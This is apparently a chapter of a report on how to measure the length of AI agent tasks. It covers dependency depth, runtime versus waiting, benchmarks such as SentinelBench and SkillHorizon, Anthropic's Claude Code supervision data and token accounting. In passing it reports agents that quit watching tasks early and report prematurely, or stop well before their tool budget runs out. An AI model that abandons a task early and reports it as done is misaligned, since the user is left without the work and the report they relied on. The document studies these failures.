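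Most tasks fall somewhere between these cases. To find out where, a tester can draw a graph of which operations depend on which.

### Drawing the graph

An evaluator lists the task's operations, then draws an arrow from one operation to another wherever the second needs the first one's result. For coding tasks, *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) connects two pieces of work if the agent doing one must see some output of the other before it can finish. The task's work is the number of operations, and its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain of arrows.

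To find the longest chain by hand, write 1 next to every operation that needs nothing. Give every other operation a number one higher than the highest number among the operations it needs. The largest number is the depth. Here is the method for a business trip:

| Operation | What it needs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the conference dates | Nothing | 1 |
| Look up the travel budget | Nothing | 1 |
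| Search for flights | Dates | 2 |
| Search for hotels | Dates | 2 |
| Choose a flight and a hotel | Flights, hotels, budget | 3 |
| Book the flight | The choice | 4 |
| Book the hotel | The choice | 4 |

This task has a work of 7 and a depth of 4. An agent's log might list the seven operations in a row, but that order alone doesn't justify drawing an arrow from one operation to the next. The agent may have searched for flights before hotels only because it had to do one of them first.

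*GRADE* (2026) infers dependencies between steps from logs by linking steps that use the same file or data. In coding and web runs, linked steps were typically two to four steps apart. In tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 76% of the links spanned at least ten steps. A long span means the agent may have to use something it read much earlier, which tests its memory but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The links are approximate, because an agent can open the same file twice without the second time depending on the first.

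### Two tasks with forty operations

Suppose an agent has to collect the prices of ten parts from ten suppliers. For each part, it opens the supplier's website, finds the part, reads the price and enters it in a table. This task has a work of 40 operations and a depth of 4. Another agent has to repair a program with 40 faults, each of which stops the program before it reaches the next one. If we count each repair as one operation, its work is also 40, but its depth is 40.

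The table shows the shortest possible time for each task if every operation takes a minute and the agents lose no time coordinating.

| Agents | Ten prices | Forty faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 40 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |

The time can't fall below the depth, or below the work divided by the number of agents. Adding agents stops helping with the prices once there are ten. It helps with the faults only if several agents try different repairs for the same fault and one finds the answer sooner. That could make each operation faster, but there would still be forty in a row.

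When operations take different amounts of time, the slowest chain may not be the one with the most operations. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore adds up the time along each chain to find the one that determines the finishing time.

Real agents also lose time when they share work. *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that parallel workers must each rediscover conventions and decisions that a single agent would learn once. They must then make their results fit together, and the slowest worker holds up the rest.

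*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested parallel agents on 233 office and web tasks. A planner sent out rounds of workers, up to five at a time by default, each with its own desktop. The researchers counted only the steps of the worker that took the most in each round. If three workers took 6, 8 and 20 steps and a fourth took 5 in the next round, the count would be 25, although the workers took 39 steps in total. By this count, the system needed roughly half as many steps as the strongest single agent. It succeeded on 46.4% of tasks, 12.9 percentage points more than that agent.

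Some of that saving may come from other differences between the two systems, such as their different models. The count also leaves out the planner's own steps. *MS-Eval* (2026) uses a similar count that includes the main agent's steps, so figures from the two sources aren't directly comparable.

Dividing a task among several agents can make the result worse if the task has no parts that can be done separately. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the best teams of agents scored about 75% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where different agents could study news, company filings and operations. On PlanCraft, a test of planning how to craft objects, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The teams split jobs of only a few steps into unnecessary subtasks and used their tokens on messages to each other.

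The gain on financial analysis may be unusual. *PACE* (2026) compared teams of agents with repeated samples from a model and found that the teams did slightly worse on average and did better in only about a quarter of 360 comparisons.

### When every part has to succeed

We can't distinguish the prices from the faults by success rates alone. If an agent gets each operation right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, its chance of success is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, on both tasks. If it has to solve a thousand maths problems and gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect score is about 1 in 23,000. Someone who saw only that figure would think the task was extremely long, although no problem takes a person more than an hour.

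Checking the parts separately removes most of this effect. Suppose somebody checks the ten prices and has the agent redo any wrong ones once. The chance that each price is right rises from 96.1% to 99.8%, so the chance that all ten are right rises from 67% to 98.5%. For the thousand maths problems, allowing up to two retries each would raise the chance of a perfect score to 99.9%.

With the forty faults, if nobody checks until the end and the agent then has to start again, a second attempt raises its chance of success to only 89%. Checking and retrying after every repair would raise it to 99.6%, but each check has to happen before the next repair. The prices can all be checked at the end, because one wrong price doesn't affect the other nine.

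These figures assume that the checks are reliable and that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. Agents often fail the same task every time, so some of the thousand problems would probably remain unsolved. A tester should then report the share of problems solved, because an all-or-nothing score would record a good result, such as 990 out of 1,000, as a failure.

### Depth in terminal tasks

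A chain of operations can be longer than the chain of turns, because a script can pass one command's result to the next before the model reads any output. For example, an agent that already knows a supplier's website could use one script to run all four dependent operations needed to look up a price.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, therefore measure depth in turns. Their November 2026 study covers tasks in a terminal, where an agent types commands and reads the output. A task's depth, *D*\*, is the number of turns that must come one after another because the agent can choose the next commands only after reading the last output:

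*D*\* = min over π of max over *e* of *n*(π, *e*)

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands, *e* is a possible starting state of the computer, and *n* is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The states differ only in details the instruction leaves open, such as software versions, default settings or the contents of files. *D*\* is the fewest turns that are enough whichever of these states the agent starts from.

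Suppose an agent has to restart a web server that could be one of two common programs. The agent can write a script that checks which one is installed and restarts it, so the task takes one turn. If the restart produces an error the agent could not have anticipated, the agent needs another turn to read the message and respond.

The task's work, *W*\*, is the fewest lines of commands and file content that someone who knew the starting state would need to complete it. Exploring the computer and recovering from surprises therefore add to depth but not to work.

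Work and depth are both hard to measure exactly. Huang and colleagues estimate work by counting the lines of a reference solution. To estimate depth, they tell an agent it has 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stop it when it reaches that limit, and record the lowest limit at which it succeeds. They run this test with two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and keep the lower estimate.

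This works only if the models combine commands when they're short of turns, so the researchers tested them on artificial tasks. One had ten independent steps. Another had ten steps that each needed the previous answer, but the models could read all the instructions from the start. Both models wrote scripts and passed all 12 runs within three turns. An older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the steps more slowly and passed none. In a control task, the researchers encrypted each step's instructions with the previous answer, so the models had to read them one at a time. No model completed the control task's six steps in three turns.

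They then examined 734 tasks from six existing collections. A language model generated the tasks in four of these, and people wrote or reviewed the tasks in the other two. The table covers the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved.

| | Generated tasks | Tasks people wrote or reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 296 | 105 |
| Median work | 68 lines | 17 lines |
| Depth of 3 or less | 94% | 90% |
| Depth of 5 or more | 6% | 10% |

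In two of the generated collections, nearly nine in ten solved tasks had a depth of 1, meaning the agent could send all its commands at once without reading any output. TMax, one of these collections, had reported an average of 16.3 turns per task. When limited to one turn, DeepSeek wrote about twice as much text as it did without a limit, presumably because it had to reason about things it would otherwise have checked.

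However, 333 of the 734 tasks have no depth estimate because DeepSeek never solved them, and some of the deepest tasks may be among these. The result shows that the generated tasks DeepSeek can solve are mostly shallow, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

### Tasks with high work and high depth

Huang and colleagues compared work and depth with other models' published success rates on the tasks people wrote or reviewed. They called a task deep if it took at least two turns, and large if its work was above the median. Tasks that were both deep and large had an average success rate at the 29th percentile of their collection. The other three groups averaged between the 53rd and 59th percentiles, so tasks that were only deep or only large were no harder than tasks that were neither.

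Across 105 tasks, deeper tasks had lower success rates even after controlling for work, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.31. The number of turns an agent took without a limit had no clear relationship with success after controlling for depth.

An agent created tasks high in both work and depth by working in real software environments and writing each part of a task from the state the previous part had left. Most of the 105 resulting tasks have six parts. DeepSeek solved 54 of the tasks. The solved tasks had a median work of 315 lines, and 44 of them had a depth of at least 40.

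In one task, the agent has to build a plugin for VPN software, install it, package it and move it. The agent copies the plugin into the folder for another program's installed version. The copy succeeds, but that program looks for plugins elsewhere, and the agent discovers this only by trying to load the plugin.

None of the six models tested passed half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best at 47%, and GLM-5.3-Flash did worst at 17%. Their success rates per part were closer, at about 88% and 74%, but over six parts these compound to 46% and 16%.

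Giving the agent one part of a task at a time can add turns, so the researchers combined the parts of each of 25 tasks into a single instruction and measured depth again. They report that depth did not decrease for 17 tasks. But the agent failed nine of those 17 at the original limit, so combining the parts may have made them harder in some other way. The test is better evidence for the other eight, which the agent still solved, but only at the original limit.

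### Planning depth

Planning depth is the number of dependent choices an agent must look ahead to make the first one well. A deep task doesn't necessarily require much planning depth, since an agent repairing forty faults can deal with each one as it appears. A traveller choosing between two flights may have to foresee that the later one lands after the last train has left, even though the whole journey has only three steps.

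*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) measured this with puzzles in which people collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others. The researchers ran eight versions of a simple planning program, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. They defined a puzzle's planning depth as the smallest number of gems the program had to look ahead to solve it.

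In one study, grid size and the number of gems varied separately, so a puzzle with eight gems could still have a planning depth of 1. The 65 people in the analysis tended to plan only as far ahead as a puzzle required.

The length of the shortest plan, the number of choices at each step and the lookahead required can all differ:

| Task | Shortest plan | Choices | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, for someone who knows the method | 1,023 moves | 2 or 3 per move | None |
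| An easy gem puzzle | 8 gems | Several routes | 1 gem |
| Ten roads from a junction, each through seven villages | 7 villages | 10 at the junction, then 1 | 7 villages |

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes the test in the last row. A model receives a list of connections between villages and a destination at the end of one road, and has to name the first village on the way there. Without writing out any reasoning, a fine-tuned GPT-4o did better than guessing with up to five villages per road, and GPT-5.4 did so with up to seven when given examples. Larger models coped much better with more roads, but only slightly better with longer ones. Models trained to write out the route backwards from the destination could handle twenty villages, the most tested. How far a model can look ahead therefore depends heavily on whether it can write down its reasoning.

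Writing down future moves doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the written reasoning of 14 models playing a board game in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research, using a different method, estimated 4 to 6 moves for people.

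Models that considered more possible first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no clear difference. The researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision 32% to 60% of the time. Restoring only the discussion of that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to 5% or less, and restoring the later moves made little further difference. This is good evidence that the models mostly ignored their own lookahead, but it comes from only one game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that people new to a game also rely on shallow search.

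Looking just one step ahead can be enough for a long task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks this gives the best possible result, while judging each step by itself gives the worst. The paper also tested agents on questions they answered by following links between facts, with added first steps that looked promising but led to bad results. Agents that judged only the next step often chose these traps. Keeping several options open helped only a little, while simulating what would follow helped much more. When every agent was forced to take the right first step, they all did about equally well. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the failure rates are out of date.

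Lookahead figures, like action counts, need a unit. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that a model's internal state gives useful information about roughly its next two tokens, but two tokens can't be compared with two moves in a game. The figures also depend on how lookahead is measured. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top chess players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another that found 13.8 for grandmasters.

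Some papers use "depth" differently. Wang, Bai and colleagues use "compositional depth" for the number of nested goals or decision points in a task, and give any purely sequential task a value of 1. By their measure, the forty faults would have a depth of 1 instead of 40.

### How far depth depends on the agent

Depth is arguably the best measure of a task's length. It captures what METR means by a long task, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. In Huang and colleagues' data, it also predicts difficulty better than the agent's turn count does.

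The main objection is that depth depends on what the agent knows. An agent that already knew where the other program looks for plugins could skip the failed attempt. The formula for *D*\* partly addresses this by using the best possible strategy, including any general knowledge that would help. But somebody still has to decide which starting states count as possible, and the estimate comes from real models. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash's runs on 160 existing tasks lowered the estimated depth of 40 of them. A better model might lower the estimates further.

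The agent's tools also affect a task's depth. In this study, the agent waited at most 60 seconds for a command before using another turn, so a ten-minute command could add about ten turns. A longer limit would make the same task shallower. The agent also saw only the beginning and end of long outputs, and had to use extra turns if it needed the middle.

Human time has similar problems, since a project's maintainers can be many times faster than newcomers. The objection is a reason to state the measurement conditions, but not to give up on depth. Depth is the better guide to whether more agents could speed up a task. Human time is more useful for comparing tasks from different fields, because researchers have measured it on many more kinds of work. Any report should give the amount of work alongside depth, since deep tasks with little work were no harder than average.

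For the VPN task, a tester could report the work as 162 lines in the reference solution, and the depth as a pass in 37 turns and a failure with a limit of 20. The tester could also list the models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) and the scaffold (terminus-2, with waits of up to 60 seconds per command).

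## Separating runtime from waiting

You can't tell how long a run of a task will take from the task's depth, because a single turn can last a second or a whole night. Runtime, the clock time of a run, is the easiest measure of length to record, but it includes both working and waiting time.

### What a 30-hour run shows

An agent that ran for 30 hours does not necessarily have a 30-hour time horizon, because a time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person.

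Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR thinks this is largely because agents take fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 30-hour task in seven and a half hours.

Converting a runtime into human work is much less certain. If the same agent worked usefully for all 30 hours, it did 120 hours of human work, but if it spent 28 of those hours waiting for a slow computer, it did only about eight. It may have achieved nothing, like the agent in the simulated company that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from a colleague it had never contacted. The announcement also describes only one run, probably one that went well, whereas a time horizon depends on success rates over many tasks.

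Runtime also changes for reasons unrelated to the task. METR doesn't report how long agents take because this varies so much with the company running the model and the agent's setup. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. If an agent spends 60 minutes generating text and 30 minutes running tools, fast mode cuts the run from 90 minutes to 54, even though the agent does the same things.

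Adding up the runtimes of several agents also hides how long any one of them ran. Infobae reports that in October, each OpenAI researcher used the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours of agent work in 24 hours, which is possible because researchers run agents in parallel. At peak times, two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running.

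### Logging a run

To separate work from waiting, a tester can put every stretch of a run into one of four categories: the model generating text, a tool executing, the agent waiting for an outside event, or the agent waiting for a person. The first two together make up the active time. Here is an invented run in which an agent repairs a program:

| What happens | Category | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
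| The agent reads the code and writes a repair | Model generation | 6 |
| The agent runs the tests | Tool execution | 4 |
| The user takes a while to approve the repair | Waiting for a person | 95 |
| The next scheduled build hasn't finished yet | Waiting for an outside event | 70 |
| The agent reads the build report and writes a summary | Model generation | 5 |

The runtime is three hours, of which 15 minutes, or about 8%, is active time. Based on the log, a faster model could save at most 11 minutes, while a user who approved the repair immediately would save 95 minutes.

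A slow build that the agent starts itself could count as either tool execution or waiting. The log shows tool execution if the agent's command doesn't return until the build ends, but waiting if the agent starts the build in the background and checks on it later. One workable rule is to count the first minute of any command as tool execution and the rest as waiting, so that the build is labeled the same way in both cases. The tester should report the one-minute limit, because the rule also counts most of a long calculation as waiting.

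Active time can be longer than runtime when agents work in parallel. If four agents work at the same time for 30 minutes each, their active time together totals two hours, but the runtime is half an hour. A report should therefore also give the number of agents.

### A ten-hour watch

Some tasks consist almost entirely of waiting. Suppose an agent has to monitor a training run for ten hours and report any problems. If it makes 60 checks of ten seconds each, it is active for ten minutes, or 1.7% of the runtime, so calling this a ten-hour task greatly exaggerates the work involved.

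The same problem affects human time. If their checks took as long as the agent's, a person doing this job would also take ten hours from start to finish but work for only about ten minutes. METR defines the time horizon in terms of human labour, so a tester who times people on such a task should stop the clock while they wait.

How often the agent should check depends on how quickly it needs to react. If something is equally likely to go wrong at any moment, the agent will notice it after half the interval between checks, on average:

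| Time between checks | Checks in ten hours | Active time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 100 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 30 minutes |

Halving the delay doubles the number of checks. An agent can do better if it knows roughly when to expect the event. For a build that nearly always takes between 45 and 55 minutes, it could first check after 45 minutes and then check every minute. It would notice the end of the build as quickly as if it had checked every minute from the start, with far fewer checks.

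Current agents are bad at waiting, according to Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*. They either check too often, which uses up tokens and risks a mistake with every extra action, or give up after a few attempts. *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, which adjusts how often an agent checks and manages what stays in its context, so that the agent can keep watching for hours or days without getting sidetracked.

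### Testing whether agents can wait

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that involve waiting, set on ten imitation websites that include an email service, a job site and a stockbroker. A script changes each site while the agent is using it, so emails arrive, share prices move and new jobs appear. In one task, the agent must watch the jobs page, apply for any new role that requires Kubernetes (a tool for running software on many computers), and tell the user. Any web agent that starts from a command line can be tested, whereas some related benchmarks, including Meta's Gaia2, require a particular framework.

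In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to watch for the event and report it. In 42, it also has to do something, such as open each chat to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the time runs out. Without these 20 tasks, an agent could do well by waiting nine and a half minutes of every ten-minute task and then reporting that the event had happened.

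Each agent had one of two waiting tools. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a number of seconds that the agent chooses. The watching tool takes a description of an event to wait for, such as "a new email arrives". Once a second, it compares the page's text with an earlier copy, and if anything is new, it prompts the model to judge whether the event has happened. The agent resumes when the model judges that it has, or when a time limit runs out.

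The researchers tried both tools with three models. They then repeated the test with the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on versions of the tasks that lasted up to 40 minutes instead of ten. The table gives GPT-5.4's results.

| | Watching tool, 10 minutes | Sleep tool, 10 minutes | Watching tool, 40 minutes | Sleep tool, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
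| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median delay after the event | 52 seconds | 42 seconds | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

The longer versions require the same actions and differ only in how far apart the events are. With the sleep tool, the extra waiting quadrupled the median cost, and the agent completed 12 fewer tasks. Most of its failures came from stopping before the event happened. With the watching tool, the cost roughly doubled, and the number of completed tasks fell from 75 to 69. That drop could easily be chance, since there are only 100 tasks.

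Agents with the sleep tool slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, so they repeatedly checked and found nothing new. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per ten-minute task with the sleep tool and 6 with the watching tool. It reacted 10 to 16 seconds sooner with the sleep tool, which might matter for trading shares but not for applying for a job.

Giving up early was a problem even in the ten-minute version. GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool failed 6 of the 20 tasks in which nothing happens. In one run, it stopped after reporting that it had checked the chats and found no message mentioning the user. The report was accurate, but the user wanted to know when such a message arrived, so the agent should have kept checking.

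The watching tool gained five tasks where nothing happens and six that require only watching, but lost four that require an action, for a net lead of seven. Maldaner and colleagues attribute most of this lead to the tasks where nothing happens, though the gain was larger on the watching-only tasks. The tool probably lost the four tasks because it reads the text of only one page. That page may not change in any useful way if the awaited attachment is visible only after opening a chat.

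An agent also has to remember what it is waiting for. It can tell the user when a post reaches 100 likes from one look at the page, but to tell them when the post has gained 100 more likes, it has to remember the starting number. GPT-4o, a much older model, completed 50% of the first kind of task and 23% of the second with the watching tool, though it did equally badly on both with the sleep tool. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the second kind. Remembering one number for ten minutes therefore doesn't seem to be a serious problem for newer models, but these tests don't show whether they could remember it for several days.

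A good score on the tasks without an event isn't enough to show that an agent is patient, because an agent that never noticed anything would pass them all. GPT-4o with the sleep tool passed all 20 but completed only 14% of the tasks that required an action.

Events in SentinelBench happen at random times, so an agent can't learn when to expect them. This makes the test harder in one respect than watching a build that usually takes about 50 minutes. But real waits can last for days, and the test provides little evidence of how agents handle waits that long.

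### Watching training runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work includes a real waiting task, and agents seem to do well on it. The table gives success rates for five kinds of task from OpenAI's November report. Two of the rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news story about the report.

| Kind of task | Success rate |
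|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

OpenAI also groups tasks into broader categories. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

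Monitoring has the highest success rate in the table and probably some of the longest runtimes, which fits the idea that runtime is a poor guide to difficulty. But this doesn't show that agents have learned to wait, because the success rate doesn't distinguish between different kinds of monitoring. An agent could watch a training run all night, or it could look at the run's charts once and answer a question about them, which involves no waiting.

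The rate also depends on how often something goes wrong. If four out of five training runs proceed normally, an agent that always reports everything is fine would be right 80% of the time without noticing a single problem. To judge an agent's monitoring, a manager would need to know what share of problems it caught, how long it took to report them, and how often it raised a false alarm.

OpenAI's scoring method may also favour monitoring. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If an agent misses a subtle fault that nobody else finds, the task might count as a success or be left out. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method in November, so this problem may be smaller now.

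The 79% is still some evidence that agents can wait, since agents that often quit early or forgot what they were watching for would probably do worse, at least on the longer watches. But the gap between monitoring and writing code is weaker evidence that agents are good at waiting than that they find some kinds of work much easier than others.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long people let Claude Code, its programming agent, work without stepping in. It timed Claude from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this period a "turn", but it can contain many turns in the sense used so far, so "working stretch" is clearer here.

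A working stretch leaves out the time Claude spends waiting for an answer, because the stretch ends when Claude asks a question. It includes time spent waiting for a slow tool, so it isn't quite the same as active time.

The median working stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work. These figures are most of a year old and cover only interactive use of one product.

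Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It compares the longest working stretches, which were about 42 minutes at the time of the study, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but thinks that together they suggest agents could be given more freedom.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because if Claude works five times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about an hour, which isn't far from 42 minutes. The median of 45 seconds also adds little to the comparison, because many requests are small.

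Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest stretches grew steadily. If their length depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped with each new model. Growing trust could explain the steady growth, as could more ambitious requests and improvements to the product. Anthropic also found that between August and December, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Growing trust could explain the drop in interventions too, but better models alone would have the same effect.

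### Trust and supervision

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of working stretches compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. In either case, someone may still have been watching during a long working stretch.

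Claude also ends many working stretches itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Users most often interrupted to provide missing information or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A better agent might therefore have shorter working stretches than a worse one, if it asks a useful question after two minutes instead of spending an hour on the wrong approach.

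Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

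Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of runs with at least one irreversible call could be higher, because a run can contain many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 calls would include at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55). The true share is probably lower, because an agent that emails customers does so repeatedly, while one that edits code may never do anything irreversible. Anthropic can't calculate the true share from this data because it has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same run.

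## Counting tokens and money

A run's token count is easy to get because providers charge by the token. But counts for the same run can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on which tokens are included.

### What a token count includes

A language model keeps no memory between turns, so at every turn the scaffold sends it the instructions, the record of the run so far and the latest result, and the model processes all of this before it continues. A token count can therefore include text the model reads for the first time, text it re-reads and text it writes. The text it writes may include reasoning that the provider charges for but hides from the user. If several agents share the task, the tester also has to decide whether to count every agent's text.

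Suppose a run starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens: 600 of tool results, 300 of hidden reasoning and 100 of visible text. All of it stays in the context. After 100 turns, any of these could be the run's token count:

| What the tester counts | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Visible text the model wrote | 10,000 |
| Everything the model wrote, including hidden reasoning | 40,000 |
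| All text, counted once | 105,000 |
| All text, counted every time the model processed it | 5,550,000 |

The last figure is so large because turn number k involves 5,000 + 1,000k tokens. Over n turns, that adds up to:

total = 5,000n + 1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

This gives about 5.6 million tokens for 100 turns and about 21 million for 200. The new text doubles, from 100,000 tokens to 200,000, but the total nearly quadruples. A run that uses twice as many tokens as another may therefore be much less than twice as long. Here, an agent uses twice as many tokens in 144 turns as it does in 100.

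Scaffolds can limit this growth by summarizing earlier turns. If a scaffold replaced the first 100 turns with a 5,000-token summary, 200 turns would use about 11.7 million tokens. Two agents that did 100 turns each would use 11.1 million, plus the tokens for any messages they needed to send each other.

Providers also keep processed text in a cache and charge less when the model reads it again. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that spent four days running experiments on training language models. They read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache and wrote 29.8 million to it, so they read each stored token about 150 times on average. Running the agents' models cost only $1,074. The bill can be several times larger when caching fails. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that write training tasks, one model's runs cost $746.55 because caching never took effect. With normal caching, they would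 have cost an estimated $168.20.

Published papers count tokens differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Liu and colleagues count each tool call and each result once, and leave out re-sent text and hidden reasoning. A million tokens therefore means a much longer run under Liu and colleagues' rule. In the invented run, the new text reaches a million tokens after about 1,000 turns, and by then the model has processed about half a billion tokens in total.

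### When tokens track length

Token count is a reasonable stand-in for a task's length when the same model in the same scaffold succeeds at similar tasks. If a coding agent uses 2 million tokens to fix one bug and 8 million to fix another, the second probably took more work. The comparison is much less reliable across different models or different kinds of task.

The 20-million-token runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, test whether an agent can keep a simple routine going. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that every model tested had some runs that went wrong because the model misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. But if the count includes re-reading, 20 million tokens may contain little new text. The invented run reaches that total in 195 turns, with only 195,000 tokens of new text.

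Other runs last a long time but use few tokens for their duration. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) worked on a research project for about ten weeks. The researchers didn't log its tokens systematically, but they estimate that it used tens of millions, which could be as few as one or two Vending-Bench runs use. About 90% of that time went to training models or waiting in a queue for computers.

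A more efficient model also makes the same task look shorter, because it uses fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, though the problems hadn't changed.

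Part of that difference is because Epoch AI ran o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. McFadyen and colleagues kept the effort high for every model. They found that in four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, but they found no clear change on FrontierMath.

As with action counts, a failed run can use more tokens than a successful one or far fewer, so a tester should report successes and failures separately.

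### SkillHorizon

Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems in SkillHorizon, their October 2026 benchmark, by measuring each task's tokens before any of the tested agents attempt it. They generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A program that follows fixed rules completes each task with the tools the agents will have. The task's reference workload is the total number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their results.

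This figure stays the same whichever agent attempts the task, though it is only an upper bound on what the task requires.

The tasks fall into five bands, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, with 210 tasks in each. The researchers tested five models and recorded the share of local goals each model completed, such as delivering a passenger's baggage, and how often it got the whole task right.

| Model | Local goals, 64K | Local goals, 1M | Whole tasks, 64K | Whole tasks, 1M |
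|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| Average | 90.4% | 46.8% | 75.5% | 22.3% |

In six of the seven settings, the agents completed more local goals on the largest tasks than on the smallest, but the total number of goals grew faster than the number completed.

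Many agents stopped long before reaching their limit on tool calls, which was set at the number the reference program used plus an allowance for mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 54.0% of these runs in the largest band, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the local goals and had more than half of its tool calls left, compared with 2.4% in the smallest band. A higher limit wouldn't have helped these agents unless it also changed when they stopped.

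Runs in which the scaffold had to summarize a full context completed 71.3% of local goals, compared with 37.0% for the other runs. Liu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that summarizing helps, because an agent that gives up early never fills its context. When a step depended on an earlier result that the summary had removed, agents got the step right on the first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in the context word for word.

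### The budget behind every score

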